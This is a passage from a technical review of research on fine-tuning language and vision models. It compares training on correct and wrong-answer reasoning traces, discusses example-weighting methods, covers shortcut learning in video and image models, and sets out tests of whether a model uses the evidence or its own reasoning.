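The larger puzzle is why wrong-answer maths traces did so much better than correct ones. Tian and colleagues credit the variety of the errors, which they say pushes the model towards reasoning that holds up across many kinds of failure. To show this variety, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to assign each wrong-answer trace to an error category. It put 2,599 of the 3,660 maths traces (71%) in "Evaluation System", which the prompt divides into incorrect reference answers and failures to parse a correct answer. By this classification, most of the traces were right. Only 195 were classified as having logical errors and 27 as having calculation errors.

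The judge may have accepted long, fluent traces too readily, so 71% could be too high. But if the figure is even roughly right, the experiment mostly compares sound traces with each other, and something besides errors must explain the gap.

Answer format is one possible explanation for the gap between the two kinds of training. A trace enters the correct set only if a program can match its answer to the reference, which probably favours short numbers. Traces with answers the program can't parse go into the other set. A model trained only on the correct set might then write a number where a benchmark expects a letter. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap was 21 points on MMLU-Pro and 12 on MMLU, but almost zero on maths, where numbers are the right format.

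The benchmark scores are sensitive to format. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.5% on MMLU but 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give 10%. One result fits the format explanation less well. The gap for Qwen2.5-7B was only three points on HeadQA, a medical exam that is also multiple choice.

The MMLU experiment is consistent with most of this evidence. The judge attributed only 23% of the wrong-answer traces in that set to the evaluation, and the questions were already multiple choice. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.2% on MMLU-Pro after training on correct traces and 45.8% after training on wrong-answer ones. On maths, the shifted domain in this experiment, wrong-answer traces gave scores two points higher on average, but slightly lower for two of the five models. The 53.2% is close to the 53.7% the same model reached after training on wrong-answer maths traces. Training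 on correct maths traces may therefore have suppressed an ability the model already had.

Trace length could contribute too, because filtering by correctness tends to remove long attempts at hard problems. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), this filter cut about 1,000 traces to 421 and reduced the standard deviation of their length from roughly 36,300 tokens to 8,300. The 8,192-token limit in the GLOW data narrows any length difference between the two sets, but Tian and colleagues didn't match them for length.

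Overfitting is a weaker explanation. If the model trained on correct traces had overfitted, it should have done well at first and then declined. Instead, its MMLU-Pro score rose from 30.3% after five epochs to 32.7% after twenty, while the score of the model trained on wrong-answer traces rose from 44.0% to 53.7%.

Two easy checks would help separate the explanations. One is to count how many of each model's benchmark answers the scoring program failed to parse. The other is to train only on the 1,061 maths traces that the judge considered truly wrong.

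### Wrong-answer traces in other experiments

A better-controlled comparison found almost no gap between training on correct traces and training on wrong-answer ones. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) drew 16 traces from Qwen3-4B for each of 3,000 maths questions and got 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong-answer traces. Both sets came from the same pool of questions, although the easier questions supplied more of the correct traces. After standard SFT, Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.6% on MMLU-Pro with the correct traces and 48.7% with the wrong-answer traces. On maths, training on wrong-answer traces gave about 95% of the improvement over the base model that correct traces gave, averaged across models and two training losses.

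Training on wrong-answer traces improved accuracy even on the training questions. Qwen3-4B-Base answered about 13% of them correctly before training, 36.4% after training on correct traces and 34.6% after training on wrong-answer traces. Yu and colleagues conclude that traces mainly teach a model how to organise what it already knows. They also trained two larger models, each only on questions it could already solve at least seven times out of eight. The gains on maths benchmarks were close to those from training on 3,000 randomly chosen questions.

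The choice of questions mattered little in another of their experiments. Training on 500 questions with many traces each worked about as well as training on 16,000 questions with a few each, when the total number of traces was roughly the same. This suggests that weights that depend only on the question can do little to improve maths accuracy. The earlier study of difficulty and data size found larger effects, but its difficulty bands also differed in trace length.

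Correct traces have a clear advantage when a program can check the answers exactly. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used Countdown, a task in which the model must combine three or four given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They kept only wrong-answer traces that followed the rules of the task, and trained on 7,131 traces of each kind. The table shows the highest test accuracy each model reached.

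| Model | Wrong-answer traces | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18% | 34% |

Mislabelling is unlikely here. Training on correct traces worked about twice as well as training on wrong-answer traces, but the wrong-answer traces still helped, since all three models started near zero.

On the competition problems in MATH, Chandra and colleagues compared traces from a larger Gemma model with correct human solutions. The best result with model-written traces was 23% for both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 17% and 19% with the human solutions. For Gemma-2-2B, even the traces with wrong answers gave better results than the human solutions through most of training. The model-written text started with a lower loss, and having a language model paraphrase the human solutions also helped, so part of the advantage comes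 from familiar wording.

Wrong-answer traces seem most useful when correct ones are scarce. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 512 correct traces, adding five wrong-answer traces for each correct one raised average maths accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew. They trained on every set for 15 epochs, so the model trained on the larger mixture also received about six times as many updates.

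### Favouring traces that the model finds easy

Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, target a shortcut directly. Their concern is that a student model learns to predict the answer from the question and ignores the trace it has just written. Their method, CoPeD, has two parts. The first changes the task, so that the student learns to answer after a correct trace and to rewrite an incorrect one. The second is an example weight, based on the loss on the trace, L_r, and the loss on the answer, L_a:

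$$w_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\left(-\frac{L_r + L_a + |L_r - L_a|}{\tau}\right)$$

The last term is meant to penalise a mismatch between trace and answer, but the sum of two numbers plus their absolute difference is twice the larger number, so the weight is proportional to exp(−2 max(L_r, L_a)/τ). The weight therefore favours examples on which both losses are low, which are the easy ones for the model. The answer loss has no effect on the weight when it is below the trace loss.

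The formula can give the same weight to questions with very different removal gaps. Suppose the pens and newspaper questions both have a trace loss of 0.4. With the trace in view, the answer loss is 0.02 for the pens question and 0.01 for the newspaper question, so the two get the same weight. But their removal gaps are 3.9 and 0.1. Distinguishing them requires the answer loss without the trace, which CoPeD never computes.

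If the student already follows a cue, the weighting increases its reliance on that cue. Suppose a student ignores its trace in the "altogether" problems and has an answer loss of 0.05 on ordinary problems and 3.0 on exceptions. With a trace loss of 0.4 and τ = 5 (the value used for the 7B models), an exception gets about a third of the weight of an ordinary problem.

Xie and colleagues trained on BBH with reasoning traces from GPT-3.5 and began reweighting the examples after the first few epochs. They tested on held-out BBH questions and on four out-of-distribution sets (other BIG-Bench tasks, exams written for people, easy school science questions, and hard school science questions). The table gives accuracy in percent.

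| Model | Training | BBH | Average of the four shifted sets | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Standard | 58.5 | 40.7 | 44.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Weights only | 60.9 | 46.6 | 49.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B | New task only | 63.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Both | 69.8 | 48.7 | 52.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Standard | 72.5 | 48.9 | 53.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Weights only | 74.1 | 55.6 | 59.3 |
| Mistral-7B | New task only | 74.4 | 56.2 | 59.8 |
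| Mistral-7B | Both | 75.2 | 57.7 | 61.2 |

The weights alone raised accuracy on the shifted sets by about six points, compared with about two on BBH. This pattern would be expected if the weights reduced the model's reliance on something specific to the training tasks, but also if they filtered out bad traces. GPT-3.5 solved only 42.6% of the BBH test questions without examples, so some of its traces are probably flawed, and flawed traces tend to have a high loss on either the trace or the answer. Some baseline figures also come from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gain.

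Xie and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether each answer could be derived from its trace. Averaged across the two judges, the share of answers that could be rose from 74.2% with standard training to 81.2% with the full method, compared with 86.8% for the teacher's own traces. The improvement was 3.3 points according to ChatGPT and 10.6 according to GPT-4. The evaluation used only BBH and tested the two parts of CoPeD only together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. An answer can also follow from a trace that played no part in producing it. Altering the steps and checking whether the answer changes, as in LIFT, would test more directly whether the model relied on the trace.

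### Changing direction during training

DRIVE starts by favouring easy examples and ends by favouring hard ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DRIVE*, combine an example's loss under the pretrained model, ℓ_pre, with its loss under the current model, ℓ_now. Without the method's other terms, the weight is

$$w_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{-\lambda\,\ell_{\text{pre}} + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{now}}}{\tau}\right)$$

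The constant λ falls from 1 to 0 during training. When λ is 1, the formula is the same as in FLOW, which Sanyal and colleagues designed to limit forgetting. When λ is 0, the formula gives more weight to the examples the current model gets most wrong. A further term raises the weight of examples whose internal representations differ from those of other recent examples.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on MetaMathQA, a set of maths problems with worked solutions. They measured accuracy on GSM8K and on general skills, which is the average score across commonsense questions, MMLU and Python programming. The general tests differ greatly from the training data, but they measure how much the model has forgotten rather than whether it uses a shortcut in maths. The last two rows of the table come from single runs in which the researchers reassigned the contribution scores (the numerator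 of the formula) among the examples.

| Training | General skills | GSM8K | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 51.0 | 54.5 |
| SFT | 49.5 | 76.9 | 63.2 |
| DRIVE | 57.5 | 77.0 | 67.3 |
| DRIVE, always favouring easy examples | 58.4 | 73.2 | 65.8 |
| DRIVE, always favouring hard examples | 52.2 | 79.8 | 66.0 |
| DRIVE, scores shuffled | 56.3 | 73.9 | 65.1 |
| DRIVE, scores reversed | 50.0 | 70.4 | 60.2 |

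DRIVE kept nearly all of the model's general skills and matched SFT on GSM8K. Its lead over the best rival method persisted across five matched runs on each of three models. DRIVE also has a control that GLOW lacks, in which the scores are shuffled across examples. Shuffling lowered performance by about two points on average, so it matters which example gets which score. But the shuffled version still beat SFT by about two points, nearly half of DRIVE's full lead, and kept most of the general skills. That part of the gain must come from something other than matching scores to examples, such as the term for unusual examples or a change in the effective size of the updates.

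Other recent methods add little evidence about shortcuts. *Filter-then-Weight* often beat training on the full pool while using only 5% of the examples. The exception was a small model tested on MMLU, where the pool already resembled the target data. This suggests that the method works mainly by matching the training data to the target. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) describes CIG-SFT, which concentrates supervision according to conditional information gain. On 1,000 unseen problems from the training source, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 51.8% with CIG-SFT, 50.8% with DFT and 42.4% with SFT. DFT therefore achieved most of CIG-SFT's large gain over SFT on this in-distribution test.

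### Why opposite rules can both improve results

GLOW favours examples on which the model makes slow progress and CoPeD favours easy ones, yet both report gains. One reason, suggested by the DRIVE results, is that opposite preferences can raise an overall average in different ways. Always favouring easy examples beat SFT by about 2.6 points on average, preserving old skills at some cost to the new one. Always favouring hard examples beat it by about 2.8 points, with almost equal gains on old and new skills. Shuffled scores also helped, so some of the benefit may not depend on whether the weights favour easy or hard examples.

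GLOW and CoPeD also conflict less than they seem to, because GLOW measures the change in a trace's loss and CoPeD measures its level. If one trace's loss has settled at 0.2 and another's has just fallen from 1.0 to 0.8, GLOW gives them weights of 0.50 and 0.08, with α at 1 and β at 12. CoPeD also favours the first trace, by about 1.3 to 1, if the answer losses are low.

In traces from a weak teacher, a high loss often marks faulty reasoning, so reducing its weight removes noise, but in traces from a strong teacher it may mark a step that the student still has to learn. A low loss isn't a reliable sign of quality either. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found that models reached a much lower training loss on traces from DeepSeek-R1 than on traces from gpt-oss-120b, but generalised worse. Removing the DeepSeek traces that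 most often branched into new approaches raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 points over five benchmarks. In a mixture of the two sources, a rule that favours low loss could therefore give more weight to the DeepSeek traces, even though they lead to worse generalisation.

The complexity of the traces can also reverse which token weighting works better. Yu and colleagues compared ordinary SFT with maximising each token's probability, using maths solutions averaging 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. Maximising probability gives unlikely tokens much less influence. It worked better than SFT on the shortest solutions and much worse on the longest. After training on the longest solutions, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote more than 20,000 tokens per answer when trained to maximise probability, compared with about 14,000 and 13,000 after SFT. Yu and colleagues suggest that unlikely tokens are mostly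 noise in a short solution, while in a long trace they include the points where the model has to backtrack, change approach or stop. Li and colleagues found that the base model's familiarity with the material has a similar effect, using maths and letter puzzles.

When the data contain a shortcut, it matters more whether the weights favor the exceptions or the ordinary examples. In the logistic example, giving the exceptions nine times the weight of ordinary examples cancels the training pressure to use the cue, and giving them a third of the weight increases it. A model trained the second way could still score higher on most benchmarks if the weights also removed bad traces, so we can't tell from an average gain whether shortcut use rose or fell.

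## Shortcuts that form after the data have been screened

Shortcut use is easier to measure in questions about a video or an image, because researchers can withhold the visual input and count how many questions the model still answers correctly. The same test gives a simple dependency score, which measures how much a question depends on the visual input. If the base model can answer a question from its text alone, the question doesn't need the video or image, and a developer can remove that question or reduce its weight before training.

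Like the removal gap, such a score detects only the cues that the base model already uses. Suppose a dataset asks whether someone in a clip is covering or uncovering an object, and the answer is "covering" for 70% of the clips. A base model that hasn't learned this proportion gives each answer a probability of 0.5 without the video, so every item gets the same score. After fine-tuning, the model can answer "covering" every time and be right 70% of the time. The cue is the proportion of answers across the whole dataset, so no single item contains it.

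### A screened dataset that still taught a shortcut

Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, tested screening on Something-Something v2, a collection of clips of people handling objects, each with a template that describes the action. They chose 47 templates in 16 families whose members differ only in what happens over time, such as covering and uncovering. Each question asks which description fits the clip, and the wrong options name the same objects as the right one.

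The screening removed every training and test item that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly three times out of three without the video, with the options shuffled each time. This removed 10.4% of the training items and left about 57,000. The base model then answered 19.3% of the remaining test items correctly from text alone, below the 25.7% expected from guessing, because the screening had removed items it got right. Even before screening, its text-only accuracy can't have been much above 28%, which is little better than guessing, so there was little for the screening to find.

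The table shows accuracy in percent before and after SFT. The researchers also screened Perception Test, a benchmark whose videos, questions and options all differ from the training data. The last row is for their method, VETO.

| | Training task, full input | Training task, text only | Perception Test, full input | Perception Test, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.7 | 25.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
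| Base model | 49.1 | 19.3 | 61.1 | 21.3 |
| SFT | 89.6 | 49.8 | 61.1 | 38.3 |
| VETO | 89.2 | 25.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

On the training task, the fine-tuned model answered half the questions correctly without the video. The shortcut appeared in the first epoch, so stopping early would not have prevented it. It was already strong with 1,000 training items and grew stronger with more data. All seven models tested, with up to 32 billion parameters, learned the shortcut, and each gained at least 20 percentage points in text-only accuracy. Six of the seven were not used to screen the data and started between 22% and 30%, so the filter does not explain their gains.

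Shin and colleagues don't identify the cue, and they argue that such regularities are hard to define in advance. But their description of the dataset suggests one. Eight of the families have only two templates, so the researchers added wrong options from related families to give each question four choices. The added options are never correct, so a model that learns to ignore them can guess between the other two and be right half the time. These eight families supply 43% of the test items, so this rule alone would give a text-only accuracy of about 36%. Some templates are also more common than others, which could explain part of the remaining accuracy.

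### When a learned prior is a fault

A rise in text-only accuracy isn't always a fault. If 70% of clips show covering and a clip is too blurred to favor either answer, "covering" is the best guess. Shin and colleagues raise this objection and reply that the answer depends on whether the regularity holds elsewhere and whether the model still uses the video.

The model still used the video on the training task, where the gap between full-input and text-only accuracy grew from 30 to 40 points. On Perception Test, the gap shrank from 40 to 23 points while full-input accuracy stayed the same. The researchers conclude that the shortcut had replaced part of the model's use of the video.

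The filter exaggerates this second result. The base model's 21.3% is low because the researchers had removed the questions it could answer without the video. A fine-tuned model whose text-only guesses were unrelated to the base model's would score 33.3%, so 12 of the 17 points need not come from a shortcut. The model's confidence is better evidence of a shortcut. Without the video, the base model's answer entropy on Perception Test was 82% of the maximum, close to undecided. After SFT it was 33%, so the model had become confident in its text-only answers, though they were only five points better than guessing.

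VETO's results are also relevant to the objection. It reached almost the same accuracy on the training task even though its text-only accuracy was no better than guessing, so the learned prior added at most half a point of accuracy. The prior could help more in a task where the videos are less conclusive.

### Keeping the update away from the text

VETO, short for Video-Evidence Training via Orthogonal projection, leaves the data and the loss alone and restricts how the weights can change. It works with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that keeps each weight matrix W fixed and learns a small update ΔW to add to it. The procedure has three steps:

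1. Run the base model on 400 questions without their videos, and record the vectors that enter each weight matrix.
2. Find the directions that account for 95% of the squared length of these vectors, and store them as the columns of a matrix U. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this takes about 250 directions per matrix, or 7% of the total.
3. Fine-tune as usual, but after every training step remove the part of the update that responds to those directions:

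$$\Delta W \leftarrow \Delta W\,(I - UU^{\top})$$

Suppose the input has only two dimensions, and text-only inputs lie along the first. An update of (3, 2) adds 3 to the output for the text-only input (1, 0). The projection turns the update into (0, 2), which adds nothing for that input. If the video moves the input to (1, 0.5), the projected update adds 1, so the model can still learn from the video. In the real model, the share of the input's squared length in the text directions fell from 95% to 88% when the video was present, and with VETO the model learns from the part outside those directions. Unlike SART's gradient projection, VETO doesn't require a validation set in which the shortcut fails.

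The effect depends on which directions are removed and when. Removing the same number of random directions left text-only accuracy at 49.6%. Projecting once before training left it at 49.2%. Projecting once after training lowered it to 21.6% but also cut full-input accuracy to 82.4%.

The next table gives full-input accuracy on the six benchmarks Shin and colleagues used to test the models on shifted data, and the rise in text-only accuracy over the base model.

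| Benchmark | Base model | SFT | VETO | Text-only rise, SFT | Text-only rise, VETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Test | 61.1 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 17.0 | 4.9 |
| Vinoground | 55.9 | 63.5 | 66.9 | 13.5 | 7.7 |
| AoTBench | 41.3 | 53.1 | 55.2 | 10.9 | 5.6 |
| MVBench | 58.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| TVBench | 42.4 | 44.3 | 46.4 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| TempCompass | 64.0 | 65.8 | 67.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

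VETO beat plain SFT on all six benchmarks, by 1.5 to 3.4 points. Plain SFT still improved on the base model in four of them, so its shortcut did not cancel everything it had learned. On Perception Test, removing random directions gave 62.1%, which suggests that about one point of VETO's three-point lead does not depend on removing the text directions specifically.

The accuracy gains are more informative than the low text-only scores, because VETO's design nearly guarantees those low scores. The projection stops the update from affecting most of what the model computes when the video is missing. When a video is present, the model could still learn to use a text cue through the remaining directions. Pairing questions with the wrong videos would test for this. The projection also blocks legitimate new uses of text, which could be a problem in fields where the model has to learn new terminology.

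Shin and colleagues compared VETO with two methods that change the loss. Learned-Mixin +H (Clark et al., 2019) is a version of product of experts in which the weak model is a copy of the main model trained on the text alone. mDPO penalises answers that stay just as likely when most of the video is blacked out. The compute figures are for one epoch, relative to SFT.

| Method | Full input | Text only | Cost |
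|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 89.6 | 49.8 | 1 |
| SFT, options reshuffled every epoch | 89.4 | 49.4 | 1 |
| mDPO | 87.0 | 45.3 | 3.2 |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 83.4 | 32.6 | 5.1 |
| VETO | 89.2 | 25.3 | 1.06 |

The two loss-based methods were each run only once. Learned-Mixin +H used a setting published for a different dataset, so tuning might reduce its loss of accuracy. On NExT-QA and STAR, two other training sets with freely written questions, SFT raised text-only accuracy by 8.1 and 11.6 points, while VETO raised it by 1.3 points on each. SFT and VETO had similar full-input accuracy.

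### Visual dependence after training on traces

The training targets in the video experiment contained no reasoning traces. In *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied SFT on such traces with six image models and three datasets covering charts, rendered scenes of simple objects, and a mixture of visual tasks. To compute their visual dependence score, the visual counterpart of the removal gap, they replaced the image with a blank one and averaged the result over all points in the trace.

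After standard SFT, visual dependence was lower than in the original model in 15 of the 18 model-dataset combinations. Accuracy rose in 12 of those 15. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the charts rose from 79.2% to 86.6%, while its visual dependence fell from 0.97 to 0.60. The researchers repeated the test on three models and two datasets with a blurred image instead of a blank one, and visual dependence fell in all six cases.

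Sinha and colleagues interpret the fall as growing reliance on textual priors, but it could also have a harmless cause. Once a trace has stated the height of each bar in a chart, the model can read the heights from the trace instead of the image, and SFT on such traces should teach it to do so. Measuring dependence on the image only at the start of the trace would better separate the two explanations.

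The proposed remedy, Attentive-CoT (Att-CoT), adds two terms to the SFT loss. One penalises the model for giving the correct answer a high probability, relative to its probability at the end of the trace, during the first half. The other rewards attention to the image while the model writes the trace. Compared with standard SFT, Att-CoT raised visual dependence in 17 of the 18 combinations, although in half of the 18 it was still below the original model's. Accuracy on two shifted datasets, one of charts and one of rendered scenes, rose for all six models, by 1.2 to 4.7 points.

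The researchers also took 500 questions that the model had answered correctly under every method and hid the part of the image needed for the answer. Confidence in the correct answer fell by 60 points with Att-CoT and 28 with SFT on the rendered scenes, and by 44 and 16 points on the charts. This supports the claim that Att-CoT makes the model use the relevant evidence, and not just attend to the image more.

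### Scoring with a model that has seen the data

Screening gives each example a weight of zero or one. The VETO experiment is therefore evidence against fixed scores from a base model, including those that methods such as ViCoR compute before training. It did not test continuous weights or scores updated during training. Continuous weights based on the base model's scores would probably miss the same cues. In the covering example, the base model gives every answer a probability of 0.5, so any formula that converts scores to weights gives every item the same weight.

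If 70 of 100 items are "covering" and 30 are "uncovering", a text-only model trained on the same data would learn the proportions and give "covering" a probability of 0.7. Clark and colleagues weighted each example by one minus the probability of the correct answer, which here would give each covering item a weight of 0.3 and each uncovering item 0.7. Both groups would then have a total weight of 21, so always answering "covering" would no longer help. The text-only model should score only items it hasn't trained on, because it could memorise its training items and make the exceptions look easy.

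Even these weights could not fully remove the shortcut from the video data, because the pattern in the wrong options that Shin and colleagues added to the two-template families has no exceptions. The only solution is to change those options.

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) show how much a trained scorer can add. They split a benchmark into five parts, train a text-only model on four, and score the questions in the fifth, repeating this until every question has a score. Before training, the model scored 24.2% on the MMStar benchmark and 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding. Training raised the MMStar score by 5.4 points and the VSI-Bench score by 13.6, so the benchmarks differed in a way that was not visible in the untrained scores. In VSI-Bench's counting questions, for instance, more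 than half of the answers are "2".

Brown and colleagues also fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions built from VSI-Bench's templates. Its accuracy rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 without it, much like the result on Something-Something v2. They used their scores to revise benchmarks but did not train a model on reweighted data. The closest test of such training is the Learned-Mixin +H run, which used a text-only model trained on the same items. The run removed more than half of the rise in text-only accuracy but lowered full-input accuracy by six points.

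The most direct comparison of fixed and renewed scores comes from reward models, which learn from pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) rewrite the preferred response to neutralise surface features such as formatting and tone. They give less weight to pairs where this rewrite changes the model's preference a lot. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, for a four-billion-parameter model.

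| When the scores were computed | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Never (no reweighting) | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Once, before training | 38.5 | 66.4 |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 40.2 | 67.7 |
| Throughout training | 50.0 | 73.1 |

Weighting examples by scores from before training worked worse than not weighting them at all. This is probably an extreme case, because a reward model can't yet rank responses when training starts, whereas the base model in SFT already has relevant skills. The third row matters more for SFT. A single rescoring can also do harm if it happens before the model has learned the cue. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) proposes waiting until a reward model is fully trained, then diagnosing its bias, computing new weights for the data, and training again.

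Frequent rescoring made Just Train Twice perform worse, but that method selects examples the model gets wrong, and those errors disappear once the model gets the exceptions to the shortcut right. DynaCF measures the model's sensitivity to surface features, which stays high as long as the model relies on them.

Results from *PriFT* also seem to support fixed scores. *PriFT* fine-tuned a model on medical questions using only the half of the tokens with the highest probability. Accuracy was 30.6% when the frozen base model supplied the probabilities and 27.3% when the model being trained supplied them. When tokens were instead weighted in proportion to their probability, using a frozen reference model that had trained on just 2,000 examples already gave clearly worse results than using the original. But these weights are meant to preserve what the base model knows, and fine-tuning gradually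 erases that information. A developer looking for a shortcut that training is teaching needs the information that fine-tuning adds.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, measure that addition as the rise in an answer's text-only log-probability since the start of training. When they fine-tuned a vision-language model, the log-probability rose by almost the same amount with and without the image. Part of the text-only rise may come from learning how the answers are phrased, which doesn't require an image. They also added a term to the loss that penalizes the text-only change, and this gave small gains on most benchmarks. A developer could use the same quantity as a score and recompute it at each step.

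*Seeing the Image* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) already used continuous weights that are recomputed at every training step. It weights each token by how much the image raises its logit, which takes one extra forward pass per step. This improved most of the paper's benchmark scores, for example from 63.8% to 67.2% on chart questions for a 13-billion-parameter model. The paper doesn't report text-only accuracy. As in the published LIFT loss, the formula normalises the weights within each response, so it can't give one example more influence than another. If the target is a single option letter, as in many video questions, the weight cancels out.

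## Testing whether the model generalises or only scores higher

A developer can't tell from a higher score whether weighting the examples has reduced shortcut use. Tests that withhold the evidence, or alter the problem or the reasoning trace, are more informative. Each test should compare the base model with models trained by plain SFT and by weighted SFT on the same data.

### The four-way accuracy test

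This test compares full-input accuracy with ablated-input accuracy, which is accuracy when the tester withholds the evidence a proper answer needs. A developer can run it in five steps:

1. Choose an in-distribution test set and at least one shifted set, and write down how the shifted set differs from the training data.
2. Make a second copy of each set without the evidence, such as the video, the image or the passage.
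3. Make the model answer every question. Shin and colleagues take the option letter with the highest probability, so a model can't hide a shortcut by declining to answer.
4. Score all three models on all four sets.
5. Compare each ablated score with the base model's score and with the best blind guess. On Shin and colleagues' video questions, random guessing scores 25.7%, and always choosing the most common letter scores 26.6%.

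If the base model helped to screen the test questions, its ablated score starts artificially low, so the developer should also run an unscreened version of the test.

The table shows how to interpret the changes from the base model to a fine-tuned one. "Same" means any change is within the noise.

| Training task, full | Training task, ablated | Shifted, full | Shifted, ablated | Likely reading |
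|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Same | Up | Same | The model makes better use of the evidence |
| Up | Up | Up | Same | It has learned a cue specific to the training data, along with something that transfers |
| Up | Up | Same | Up | The cue has carried over and may have replaced some use of the evidence |
| Up | Up by as much | Same | Same | The cue may account for most of the gain |
| Up | Same | Same | Same | It has fitted the training task, or learned a cue that lies in the evidence itself |

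Plain SFT produced the third pattern in the video experiment, where overall accuracy on the shifted benchmark, Perception Test, stayed at 61.1%. But accuracy rose by 3.5 points on memory questions and 2.1 on physics, and fell by 3.0 on semantics. Text-only accuracy rose by about 17 points in every area except memory, where it rose by 6. A flat result is therefore worth breaking down by question type before concluding that nothing transferred.

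Accuracy on ablated inputs shows how often a model can answer without the evidence, but not whether it ignores the evidence when it is present. After SFT, the video model answered 89.6% of the training-task questions correctly with the video and 49.8% without it. It got at least 39.8% of the questions right only when it had the video, so it must have used the video on those. On the others, it may have used the video or guessed from the text.

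Confidence doesn't show whether the model generalises either. Without the video, answer entropy on the training task was 16% of its maximum after SFT and 68% after VETO. With the video, it was 2% for both. Shin and colleagues interpret the 16% as a sign that the SFT model has settled on an answer before seeing the video. But that model changed its answer on at least 40% of the questions when given the video, so many of its initial guesses were not final.

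A more direct measure, which needs no new data, is how often the model repeats its wrong answers from the test without the evidence when it is given the evidence. Shin and colleagues don't report this rate for the video experiment, but the accuracies imply that it was at most 21% on the training task and at most 63% on Perception Test.

Withholding evidence works best for multiple-choice questions. If the answer is a number that the model has to work out, accuracy without the evidence will be near zero whether or not the model uses a shortcut. The test also misses any cue that disappears along with the evidence, such as the background of a bird photograph or the word "altogether" in a word problem.

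### Altering the problem

A tester can find such cues by changing the problem and checking whether the answer changes as it should. The table shows this test for a problem with the "altogether" cue.

| Change | Problem | Correct answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ann has 5 apples and Bo has 7. How many do they have altogether? | 12 | |
| New numbers | Ann has 38 apples and Bo has 47. How many do they have altogether? | 85 | The model memorised the original, or finds the larger sum hard |
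| New wording | Ann puts her 5 apples in an empty basket and Bo adds his 7. How many are in it? | 12 | The model needed the word "altogether" |
| Irrelevant clause | Ann has 5 apples and Bo has 7, of which 3 are green. How many do they have altogether? | 12 | The model uses every number it finds |
| Misleading cue | Ann and Bo have 12 apples altogether. Ann has 5. How many does Bo have? | 7 | If the answer is 17, the model followed the cue |

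The last change is the most direct test of a shortcut because a model that uses the shortcut should give a particular wrong answer. It still needs a control, since a model that is bad at subtraction would also fail. The control problem requires the same subtraction but leaves out the cue: "Ann and Bo share 12 apples. Ann has 5. How many does Bo have?" If a model scores 90% on the control and 60% on the version with the cue, the cue lowers its score by 30 percentage points.

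In a yes-or-no task, every wrong answer to a problem with a misleading cue is the answer the cue suggests, so accuracy on these problems is enough to show how often the model gives that answer. Cao and colleagues tested SART this way.

HANS, the word-overlap test from 2019, is an early misleading-cue test for language models. In 2023, Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to grade-school maths problems in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, and accuracy fell sharply. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned problems from GSM8K into templates with replaceable names and numbers. Adding one clause that only seemed relevant lowered some models' accuracy by up to 65%.

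*MATH-Perturb* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) changed 279 hard competition problems in two ways, one that kept the original solution method valid and one that made it fail. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points on the second kind, and the researchers found that models often applied a familiar method without checking whether it still worked. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but a developer can use the same kinds of change to test a newly fine-tuned model, as in the Sokoban experiment with renamed moves.

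Testers often alter only the problems that a model solved in their original form, which exaggerates the drop in accuracy. Suppose a model samples its answers and solves each problem 80% of the time. If the tester keeps only the problems the model solved on the first attempt and asks them again unchanged, the model will get 80% of them right, which looks like a 20-point drop. Asking these original problems a second time gives the right baseline.

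### Altering the trace

The next tests check whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, define two measures. The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), builds on work from 2023 that cut traces short. The model writes a trace of T tokens and an answer. The tester then cuts the trace after k tokens, makes the model answer at once, and records the probability p_k that it gives to its original answer. With p_T for the probability after the full trace,

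$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\bigl(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\bigr)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and 1 if one is 0 and the other is 1.

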